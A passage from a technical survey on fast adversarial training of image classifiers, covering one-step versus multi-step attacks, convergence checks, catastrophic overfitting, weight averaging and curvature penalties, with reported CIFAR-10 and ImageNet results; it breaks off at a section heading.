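For an ℓ∞ ball, the corresponding equation is v = ε·sign(∇L(x + v)). FGSM satisfies it if no component of the gradient changes sign between x and the perturbed input. A component close to zero can easily change sign, and each change moves that pixel by 2ε.

Suppose the gradient in the worked case is (1, −0.01) instead of (1, 0). K is still 0.4. FGSM steps to (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.081. The gradient there is (0.8, 0.19), so the next iterate is (0.1, 0.1), which satisfies the equation and raises the loss by 0.119. One step therefore gives only 68% of the possible rise. Mehouachi and Jabari could extend their argument beyond the ℓ2 norm only by assuming that every gradient component stays away from zero.

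Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, turned sign changes into a test of whether more steps are worthwhile. The Frank–Wolfe method moves part of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation at each step:

v ← (1 − γ)v + γε·sign(∇L(x + v))

If a share s of the signs changes between the first two steps, the ratio of the resulting v's ℓ2 norm to the largest value the ball allows is √(1 − 4sγ(1 − γ)). For γ = ½, this ratio is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.84 when 30% do. A ratio near 1 means that the later steps barely moved the perturbation. Their training method measures the ratio on the first few batches of each epoch, then halves the number of steps if the ratio is high and adds two if it is low.

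On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this method reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes of fine-tuning, compared with 45.38% in 49.8 minutes for PGD-10. However, PGD-2 reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, so taking two steps achieved most of the time saving.

### Choosing the norm from the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari's own training method keeps to one step but changes its shape. For an ℓp ball with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the one-step perturbation is

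vᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q − 1)

With g = (1, −0.01), an ℓ∞ step moves both inputs by the same amount. An ℓp step moves the second input 63% as far as the first at p = 11, 10% as far at p = 3, and 1% as far at p = 2. In the example above, the p = 3 step raises the loss by 0.098, more than FGSM's 0.081, although it is a smaller perturbation.

The method picks p separately for each training image, according to how concentrated the gradient is. It uses the participation ratio

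PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

which ranges from 1, when a single pixel carries the whole gradient, to the number of inputs d, when all components are equally large. The cosine of the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps is √(PR₁/d). If the gradient is concentrated, the angle is large, and FGSM makes full-size changes to many pixels whose gradients are close to zero. The method then lowers p enough to shrink the angle by a chosen fraction, typically 1% to 10%. To first order, this requires

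q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1)/ΔH

where τ is the cosine of the target angle. The entropy gap ΔH is the sum of (ρᵢ − 1/d)·log ρᵢ over all inputs, with ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁.

The extra arithmetic is negligible, and training took 2% longer than with FGSM. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way classified 28.35% of images correctly under PGD-50 at 4/255, compared with 25.86% after FGSM training. At 6/255 it reached 19.79%, while the better of two methods that add random noise reached 17.12%. At 2/255 it was slightly less accurate than the FGSM-trained model. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier publication, and PGD-50 is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

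On CIFAR-10, the method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best one-step methods. That version added a random start and a consistency term to the training loss, although the basic method's main attraction is that it needs neither noise nor regularisation. Training never computes K or a second iterate, so it includes no check on whether the single step is close to a fixed point.

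### Measuring how far a search has converged

A direct check is possible at almost no cost, because PGD already computes the gradient at each perturbed input. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition, which for an ℓ∞ ball is

c(v) = max over ‖u‖∞ ≤ ε of (u − v)·∇L(x + v) = ε‖∇L(x + v)‖₁ − v·∇L(x + v)

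It measures how much further the loss could rise within the ball if the loss were linear with its current gradient. At v = 0 it equals ε‖g‖₁, the first-order estimate of an attack's damage. It is zero if v satisfies the fixed-point equation or if the gradient vanishes. Replacing ‖·‖₁ with ‖·‖₂ gives the version for an ℓ2 ball. In the first worked case, that version falls from 0.1 to 0.0020 after one step, and the true remaining rise is then 0.0019.

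On a small CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues found that test images with lower c had higher loss and lower accuracy. They also trained networks with PGD at several step sizes. The most robust networks had values of c closest to zero during training, even though all the networks had almost the same distribution of adversarial losses.

The precision needed changed during training. PGD reached low values of c easily at epoch 10 but not at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues suspected that strong early attacks caused overfitting, so they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD afterwards. This improved both final robustness and the convergence of the later searches. A low c early in training may partly reflect small gradients, since c shrinks with the gradient, but that would not change the result of the FGSM experiment.

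Wang and colleagues then made the schedule gradual. The search on each image stops once c drops below a threshold, which falls linearly from 0.5 to zero by epoch 100. On a wide ResNet this gave 48.70% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.27%. Stopping early should also save computation, but they did not report training times.

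### Confining the search to the first layer

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) starts from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory that gives necessary conditions for the best way to steer a system over time. It treats each layer of the network as a time step and the activations as the system's state. The perturbation changes only the starting state, so it enters the conditions only through the first layer.

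Let f₀ be the first layer and p the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. The principle requires the worst perturbation to maximise

p·f₀(x + v)

over the ball, with p held at its value for that perturbation. If the first layer is linear, with weight matrix W, the maximiser for an ℓ∞ ball is ε·sign(Wᵀp). By the chain rule Wᵀp is the input gradient at x + v, so this is the fixed-point equation again.

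The resulting algorithm, YOPO-m-n, works as follows:

1. Run a full forward and backward pass at the perturbed input to obtain p.
2. Hold p constant and update v n times, using only the first layer.
3. Repeat both steps m times, adding up the weight gradients along the way, and then update the weights.

PGD training discards the intermediate perturbations, whereas YOPO uses them to train the weights. The table gives results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

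| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matched PGD-10 in less than a fifth of the training time. Zhang and colleagues estimated that it needs about as much computation per epoch as PGD-5, but PGD-5 took more than three times as long to train, so much of the saving probably came from training for fewer epochs. On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 96.56% for PGD-40 training and 77.00% for PGD-10 training. These tests predate AutoAttack.

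The first-layer updates are accurate only while p stays nearly constant. If the first layer is linear, Wᵀp does not change during step 2, so n small updates are equivalent to one update n times as long. In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) proved that the error from holding p constant grows in proportion to n − 1. Their bound on the overall error has one term that shrinks as the total number of updates mn grows and another that increases with (n − 1)². Beyond some point, more first-layer updates should therefore make the result worse. In their MNIST experiments, with m set to 5 or 10, robust accuracy fell quickly once n was too large. The proof does not cover ReLU networks.

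### Multi-step training as an operator-norm penalty

Where the network is linear, let J be the Jacobian of the class scores, and suppose the attack maximises ‖Jv‖₂, the distance between the clean and perturbed scores. The gradient of this distance points along JᵀJv, so the fixed-point iteration repeatedly computes JᵀJv and rescales it to length ε. This is the power method for finding the largest singular value of J, which is its operator norm, the largest factor by which J can stretch an input.

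Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that multi-step training on this loss is equivalent to penalising the operator norm at each training input, and proved versions for other pairs of norms. The exact result requires the whole ball to lie in one linear region of a ReLU network, the step size to go to infinity, and the loss to be based on the distance between scores instead of cross-entropy.

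Suppose J has singular values 3 and 2, and the search starts halfway between the two corresponding directions. The stretch factor is 2.55 at the start, 2.86 after one iteration and 2.97 after two. Roth and colleagues argue that one-step training and input-gradient penalties protect poorly because a single iteration often doesn't get close enough to the dominant direction.

They tested the connection on CIFAR-10 by penalising the operator norm directly, using ten power iterations. The resulting network was as robust to a ten-step ℓ2 attack as an adversarially trained one and had similar clean accuracy (84.6% and 83.6%). The adversarially trained network used the cross-entropy loss, so the similarity extends somewhat beyond what the theorem covers. Both networks were close to linear throughout the training ball. The direct penalty takes as much computation as PGD training, so the equivalence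 helps explain multi-step training but does not make it faster.

### Points that satisfy the conditions without being the worst

The earlier quadratic example with c = 20 has loss v + 10v² and ε = 0.1, which gives K = 4. Three perturbations in its ball have a first-order stationary condition of zero:

| v | Loss rise | Gradient | Satisfies the fixed-point equation | c(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (worst perturbation) | 0.2 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
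| −0.1 (poor local maximum) | 0 | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| −0.05 (minimum) | −0.025 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

The first and second rows both satisfy the fixed-point equation, so without K < 1, satisfying it does not prove that v is the worst perturbation. PGD ends at −0.1 from a quarter of random starting points. YOPO can stop there too, because its condition reduces to the same equation when the first layer is linear.

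The stationary condition is weaker still, because its value is zero even at the minimum of the loss. The value is also near zero at the clean input of a defensively distilled network, whose gradient has vanished although adversarial examples remain. A value of zero would certify the worst perturbation if the loss were concave in the ball, and the convergence proofs of Wang and colleagues and of Seidman and colleagues assume strong concavity. Mehouachi and Jabari instead assume convexity, and their plots of the loss around CIFAR-10 images show it emerging within ten epochs. If that is typical, a low value shows that the search has converged, but not that it has found the worst perturbation.

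The power method can also stall at a saddle. With singular values 3 and 2, a search that starts exactly along the weaker direction stays there. In that direction v satisfies the fixed-point equation, but the stretch factor is only 2. Rounding or a random start will introduce a component along the dominant direction, but if that component starts at 1% of the other, it takes about six iterations to catch up. A short search can therefore underestimate the operator norm. Even the exact norm guarantees nothing about parts of the ball where the network's linear behaviour has changed.

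## Catastrophic overfitting: how training defeats a one-step surrogate

A small K guarantees that one step comes close to the worst perturbation, but only for the current weights. Later updates can lower the training loss by making the surrogate inaccurate, so a surrogate that was accurate for many epochs can become useless.

One-step training minimises ℓ(x) + εq, where q is the average slope of the loss between the clean input and the end of the step. Training can reduce q by flattening the loss throughout the ball, or by bending it so that it rises and falls again by the end of the step. For example, suppose moving a single input by v raises the loss by a·v(1 − v/ε), with ε = 0.1. With a = 1, this is the earlier quadratic with c = −20. A larger a makes the hump between v = 0 and v = 0.1 taller.

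| a | Slope at the clean input | Loss rise at the end of the step | q | Largest loss rise, at v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The training loss is the same in all three rows, so minimizing it does not stop the hump from growing. A two-class model with a clean loss near zero misclassifies the input once the loss passes log 2 (about 0.69), as it does in the bottom row. FGSM steps over the hump, while PGD with steps of 0.02 ends at 0.04 or 0.06, where the loss has risen by 2.4.

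### The collapse

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case, in which an 18-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the one-step surrogate was nearly exact until shortly before it failed.

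Several observations fit the picture of a hump. Wong and colleagues found that PGD's pixel changes tended to lie near the limit on a robust network, while more of them lay between zero and the limit on a collapsed one. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found in *Make Some Noise* (2022) that the input gradients of collapsed networks were several orders of magnitude larger than before the collapse. Kim, Lee and Lee had earlier plotted the loss around images and seen a sharp peak along the FGSM direction.

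Kim and colleagues responded by checking the loss at several points along the step and choosing the size of the perturbation accordingly. De Jorge and colleagues found that this did not prevent collapse at large radii, even with twice as many points. Multiplying the perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1 prevented collapse at every radius they tried, probably because random factors leave no fixed gap between checked points where a hump in the loss could form.

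### Random starts and early stopping

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training often worked if each step began at a random point in the ball:

v = clip( η + α·sign(∇L(x + η)) )

Here η is uniform noise between −ε and ε for each pixel, and clipping keeps v within the same limits. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and attacked it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
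|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean input | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training early if accuracy suddenly dropped. This saves a usable model but gives up the rest of the training.

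"Fast Is Better Than Free" concluded that FGSM with a random start was as effective as PGD training, although its PGD-7 run had 4.6 percentage points higher robust accuracy. The robustness from one-step training was real when training did not collapse. On small MNIST networks, an exact solver verified that 96.8% of images were robust at a radius of 0.1 after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

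Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because the training examples then cover the whole ball instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 training with every perturbation moved to a corner. The resulting model reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so training does not need examples from the interior.

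They argued instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. For d inputs, the average squared ℓ2 length is

d·( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With a random start and a step size of α = 1.25ε, the expected squared ℓ2 norm of the FGSM perturbation is 0.79dε², where d is the input dimension. This is about 7/255 per pixel when ε is 8/255. FGSM from the clean input with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. In these experiments, the random start increased the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to only 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

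*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) cites another explanation, that random-start training overfits because it uses perturbations of maximum size rather than ones in the adversarial direction. The effect of step size is consistent with this. Training collapses with a step of 16/255, where clipping puts every pixel at its limit regardless of where it started. With a step of 10/255, about 38% of pixels stop short of the limit, so the final perturbation still depends on the random start.

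### Adding noise without clipping

De Jorge and colleagues removed the clipping and used more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise η between −k and k for each pixel, usually with k = 2ε, and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image. With s as the sign of the gradient at x + η, the training loss is

ℓ(x + η + εs) = ℓ(x + η) + ε·q(η)

where q(η) is the finite difference from x + η to the end of the step. Averaged over the noise, the method trains on the loss at noisy images plus a penalty on finite differences that start at many different points. A pixel with a positive gradient can end anywhere between −ε and 3ε, so a hump that one step misses is likely to catch the end of another.

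The table gives the accuracy of 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Each network is trained and tested at the same radius.

| Radius | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.43% | 79.55% | 79.47% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.62% | 57.39% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.12% | 49.58% | 51.33% |
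| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.56% | 43.30% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.43% | 38.13% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.67% | 9.60% | 32.22% |

N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these radii, or at 20/255 or 24/255, although PGD-2 training became unstable starting at 14/255. But single-step N-FGSM fell further behind PGD-10 as the radius grew, from 0.04 points at 2/255 to 3.2 at 8/255 and 4.6 at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 44.36% at 8/255 and 19.00% at 16/255.

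N-FGSM also contradicts the idea that random starts work mainly by shortening the perturbation. Its perturbations have an average squared length of (7/3)dε², more than twice that of FGSM's. The amount of noise matters more than the length. With a step of 1.25ε, training collapsed when the noise magnitude k was 0.5ε but reached 49.68% when k was ε. Without noise, it collapsed at every larger step size tested.

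The right noise level and step size depend on the setting. With a wider ResNet, de Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise level k to 4ε at ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the wider network needed a smaller step at 10/255 and 12/255. They don't prove that noise prevents collapse, but their plots show a nearly linear loss surface after N-FGSM training. The surface is similar to the one produced by GradAlign, a method that penalises misaligned gradients directly and takes about three times as much computation as FGSM training.

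### Steps that lower the loss

In the hump example, q was zero at worst. If the loss bends further, it is lower at the end of the step than at the start, and q becomes negative. The one-step training loss is then lower than the loss with no attack, so training rewards further bending. Squaring q, as Finlay and Oberman do, removes the reward for going below zero, but the squared penalty is still smallest at q = 0, and a hump of any height can have q = 0.

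Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies examples with negative q, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, and calls them abnormal adversarial examples. Lin describes a feedback loop in which training on these examples distorts the decision boundary, and the distortion produces more of them. In a random-start run at 16/255 that collapsed in epoch 9, Lin tracked the number of these examples and the change in the model's confidence on them.

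Lin's penalty discourages the model from generating such examples, and Lin reports that suppressing them can prevent collapse. The penalty targets the reward for a negative finite difference. It misses steps that return exactly to their starting loss, however high the loss rises on the way, because these don't count as abnormal. In a later benchmark, adding the penalty to noisy one-step training did not improve it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, accuracy averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points across runs, so at least one run must have nearly or completely failed.

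### Weight drift

The benchmark scores appear in Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which examines the collapse batch by batch. Pan trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. At each point Pan also saved an exponential moving average of the weights, which many training programs already keep. Each batch updates the average w̄ by

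w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

where w is the current weights. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The table shows how one of them changed over 100 batches.

| Measurement on the current weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, partly because 100 batches move the average only about 5% of the way to the new weights. The benchmark's 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs are more informative because they cover a longer period. The averaged model collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the unaveraged model in four of these runs and never collapsed in the other seven. The averaged model performs no better than chance unless its normalisation statistics are recomputed on training images.

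Pan then evaluated the model along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. Over 12 such paths, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Along the paths that ended in collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69–77% of its value, mostly in the last part of the path, yet the training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does almost nothing to bring them back.

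This matches the hump example, where the hump's height can change a hundredfold without affecting the one-step loss. But a nearly flat loss does not prove that the weights wander at random, because even a slight slope can move them far if it persists. In plain FGSM training, the averaged weights eventually followed the current ones, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias in the drift. So pure random drift does not describe the kind of run in which Pan measured the flat paths.

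The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, a warning sign visible only at a fine time scale. Accuracy under a weaker attack, PGD-3 with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% as the network collapsed, so that test did not detect the failure.

Images also failed in a partly predictable order. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures had smaller margins on clean inputs (median 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

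### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan turned these observations into a rule. After every epoch, the training program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their average. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

A threshold of eight points below the best accuracy separates ordinary fluctuation from collapse. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. On one run, the eight-point rule detected the collapse immediately, and the model finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. On the same run, a ten-point rule reacted one epoch later, after the collapse had already corrupted the averaged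 weights, and the model finished with 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 without using any measurement gave 49.99%, so the averaged weights account for most of the recovery.

The rule does not help plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's FGSM result. Pan therefore combined it with a one-step method whose averaged weights stay robust. That method trains on clean images, with two penalties on the difference between the scores for clean and perturbed images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and Tiny-ImageNet. LIET is the strongest earlier one-step method overall. The benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, so even plain FGSM scores above zero.

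| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD training | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

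Pan's method matches PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The resets explain only part of this. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and the four averaged 29.1%, while the two that did not collapse averaged 50.67%. With resets, none of the four runs collapsed, but only one triggered a reset. No CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet run in the table triggered one, so the gains on those datasets come from the penalties.

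Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The rule would also have missed one collapsed run, because the run kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images while its accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set fell to 25.6%.

### Where to anchor the finite difference

One of Pan's penalties is itself a finite difference. Let f(x) be the vector of class scores and δ the training perturbation. The attack starts at a random point x + δ₀, takes one FGSM step from there, and clips the result to the ball. The penalty is

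‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Pan describes it as an estimate of how fast the scores change along the perturbation, starting from the clean input. Unlike the loss difference in FGSM training, it grows with the change in scores whether that change raises or lowers the loss, so training can't reduce it just by making the attack lower the loss.

The alternative is to anchor it at the attack's random start:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

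Pan argues that this version produces gradient masking. It measures the change in scores along the same step the attack takes, so training can reduce this change by flattening the gradient at x + δ₀, which the attack uses. The clean anchor is harder to exploit because the scores at the end of every step must match those at the same clean image, wherever the step started, whereas with the other anchor each end point has to match only its own starting point.

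Finlay and Oberman's penalty also starts at the clean input, but it follows the gradient at that input. By Pan's reasoning, training could also reduce this penalty by flattening only the gradient it measures. Starting at the clean input helps Pan's method because the attack takes its gradient at a different point.

Pan's results are inconclusive on whether the random-start anchor destroys the robust region. The text says it does, but the only run in the appendix labelled with that anchor reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two comparable runs with a different anchor placement reached 49.92% and 49.93%. All three omitted the separate pass on clean images. Three other runs without that pass, using a heavier penalty, fell to between 5.07% and 7.80%. These may be the failures Pan means, but the appendix does not list their anchor.

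Results from other methods suggest that the anchor matters more at larger radii. The method in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* anchors its difference at the attack's starting point, which is based on earlier perturbations. It reached 49.89% in Pan's comparison at 8/255. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a variant of this method collapsed in all three runs at 16/255 and finished with 0.00% under AutoAttack. Adding a penalty that aligns predictions on clean and perturbed images to the variant kept all three runs stable and gave 22.40%. This supports the clean anchor, although the methods may also differ in other ways.

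A clean anchor adds a third forward pass to each update. Pan tried several ways to avoid the extra pass, but none worked as well. The penalties also need tuning. Pan's second penalty, which acts on a whole batch of score differences, worked well on CIFAR-10 at a weight of 4.0, but the same weight reduced accuracy to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### The backdoor account

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a hidden pattern the model has learned to associate with a particular class. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed model responds similarly to FGSM perturbations. The perturbation depends on the correct label, so it can carry information about that label. A model that learns to use this information can classify the training examples correctly without becoming robust. In their experiments, collapsed models were at least as accurate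 on FGSM-perturbed training images as on clean ones.

They propose that the network develops one pathway for ordinary image features and another for the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, perturbations from a stable network formed distinct groups by class, but those from a collapsed network overlapped completely. They interpret the overlap as a sign that the second pathway dominates the gradient. This seems to conflict with their other claim, that the perturbations contain a trigger for each class, since triggers should make the classes easier to separate. They answer that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of each perturbation.

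To test for triggers, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised perturbations for resembling it. With random-start FGSM, the penalty raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 14.76% and prevented training from collapsing. The trigger account predicts this result, but noise and several unrelated penalties also prevent collapse, so the result does not establish that triggers were the cause.

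Collapsed networks also had some weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three random-start runs and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping the outliers helped only partly. Lin's related explanation is that the network comes to rely on shortcuts that only appear robust. Lin disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training, and Zhao and colleagues quote 19.55% for that method at the same radius.

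A third test used a method borrowed from backdoor removal, fine-tuning the collapsed model on clean images for one epoch. This restored normal one-step training, but the collapse tended to return when training continued.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The three accounts describe different parts of the process and can all be partly true. A distorted loss surface explains why the one-step attack fails, weight drift explains why the training loss does not correct the failure, and a backdoor-like shortcut explains what the network might have learned. The accounts conflict on whether training pushes the weights towards collapse and whether a separate part of the network is responsible.

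The evidence favours the view that training pushes the model towards collapse, at least for plain FGSM. The averaged weights follow the collapse, and a model repaired by clean fine-tuning tends to collapse again. We would expect both if training rewarded a negative finite difference, but they would be less likely under random drift alone. Pan's improved method may behave differently, since its score penalties remove much of that reward and its averaged weights stay robust long enough for a reset to work.

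In Pan's experiments, the damage seems to be spread across features that the network also uses for clean images, rather than confined to a compact separate pathway. Eight groups of weights in the later layers contained 58% of the squared change during a collapse, but restoring the groups that had changed most, up to a fifth of the network, raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This does not rule out the outliers that Zhao and colleagues found, because individual outliers could be scattered across many layers. Zhao's group also worked at twice Pan's radius, so the results may not be directly comparable.

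A more direct test would be to restore only the outlying weights in a collapsed network. If robustness returned, that would strongly support the shortcut account. The distorted loss surface explanation has the most direct evidence, since PGD finds the high loss between the clean input and the end of the step, and randomising where the step ends prevents the collapse.

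## Measuring and penalising curvature with differences of gradients

A loss can rise and fall back within a single FGSM step only if its gradient changes along the way, and low curvature limits this change. If ‖H‖ is the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball, the linear estimate of the loss is off by at most ½ε²‖H‖ anywhere in the ball, so a step that maximises the linear estimate comes close to the true maximum. Several training methods therefore measure or penalise curvature so that an attack that takes little compute stays accurate.

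Multi-step adversarial training lowers curvature without any such penalty. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and attacked it at a radius of 4/255 before and after. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. Afterwards it was 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step did nearly as much damage as twenty. The large eigenvalues of the Hessian also shrank sharply.

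### A Hessian–vector product from two gradients

The Hessian of the loss for one CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, too many to compute at every update. Its product with a single direction takes only two gradients. For a unit vector u and a step h,

Hu ≈ [ ∇L(x + hu) − ∇L(x) ]/h

For the earlier quadratic ℓ(v) = v + (c/2)v², the gradients at 0 and h are 1 and 1 + ch, so their difference divided by h is exactly c for any step size h. Finlay and Oberman's finite difference of two losses instead gives 1 + ch/2, where the curvature term ch/2 is much smaller than the slope term 1 when h is small.

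The step size h also determines which changes in slope the curvature estimate detects. Suppose the slope of a loss is 1 up to v = 0.05 and 3 beyond it, as could happen at a ReLU kink. A step of 0.01 from v = 0 gives a curvature of 0, and a step of 0.1 gives 20. Differentiating the gradient again to get an exact Hessian–vector product at v = 0 would also give 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keep h finite because an attacker can move the input anywhere in the perturbation ball.

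### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used a gradient difference to find a direction of attack. Their method penalises the change in a model's predictions

D(r) = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

where p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The formula does not use the correct label, so the method can also train on unlabelled images.

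FGSM cannot maximise D, because D has its minimum at r = 0 and its gradient there is zero. To second order, D(r) ≈ ½rᵀHr, where H is now the Hessian of D. The worst r of length ε points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which the power method finds from repeated products Hd. One of the two gradients in the finite difference is zero, which leaves Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd)/ξ. Each update goes as follows:

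1. Draw a random unit vector d.
2. Compute the gradient of D at ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, and divide it by its length to get a new d.
3. Add D(εd) to the training loss, holding d constant.

An update with k power iterations takes k + 2 pairs of forward and backward passes. With one iteration, an update therefore takes three times as much computation as in ordinary training, compared with twice as much for FGSM.

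More iterations did not help. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was far above the second, and warn that another dataset or model might need more iterations. The form of H offers a further reason. At r = 0 it equals

Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J

where J is the Jacobian of the class scores. With ten classes this matrix has rank at most nine, so after one multiplication the search has already discarded all but nine of the 3,072 input directions.

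The same formula contains only first derivatives of the network, so virtual adversarial training limits how fast the predictions change, as a Jacobian penalty does. It does not directly limit the curvature of the loss, even though its derivation is second-order.

The reported benefits of virtual adversarial training are mostly in clean accuracy. On MNIST it lowered the test error from 1.11% to 0.64%, while adversarial training reached 0.71% with ℓ2 perturbations and 0.79% with ℓ∞. Training with noise of the same length reached 0.84%. On CIFAR-10 with all labels, virtual adversarial training lowered the error from 6.67% to 5.81%. Miyato and colleagues also found fewer mistakes on virtual adversarial examples, but they generated these with the same kind of one-iteration search used in training, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

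### Penalising curvature along the gradient

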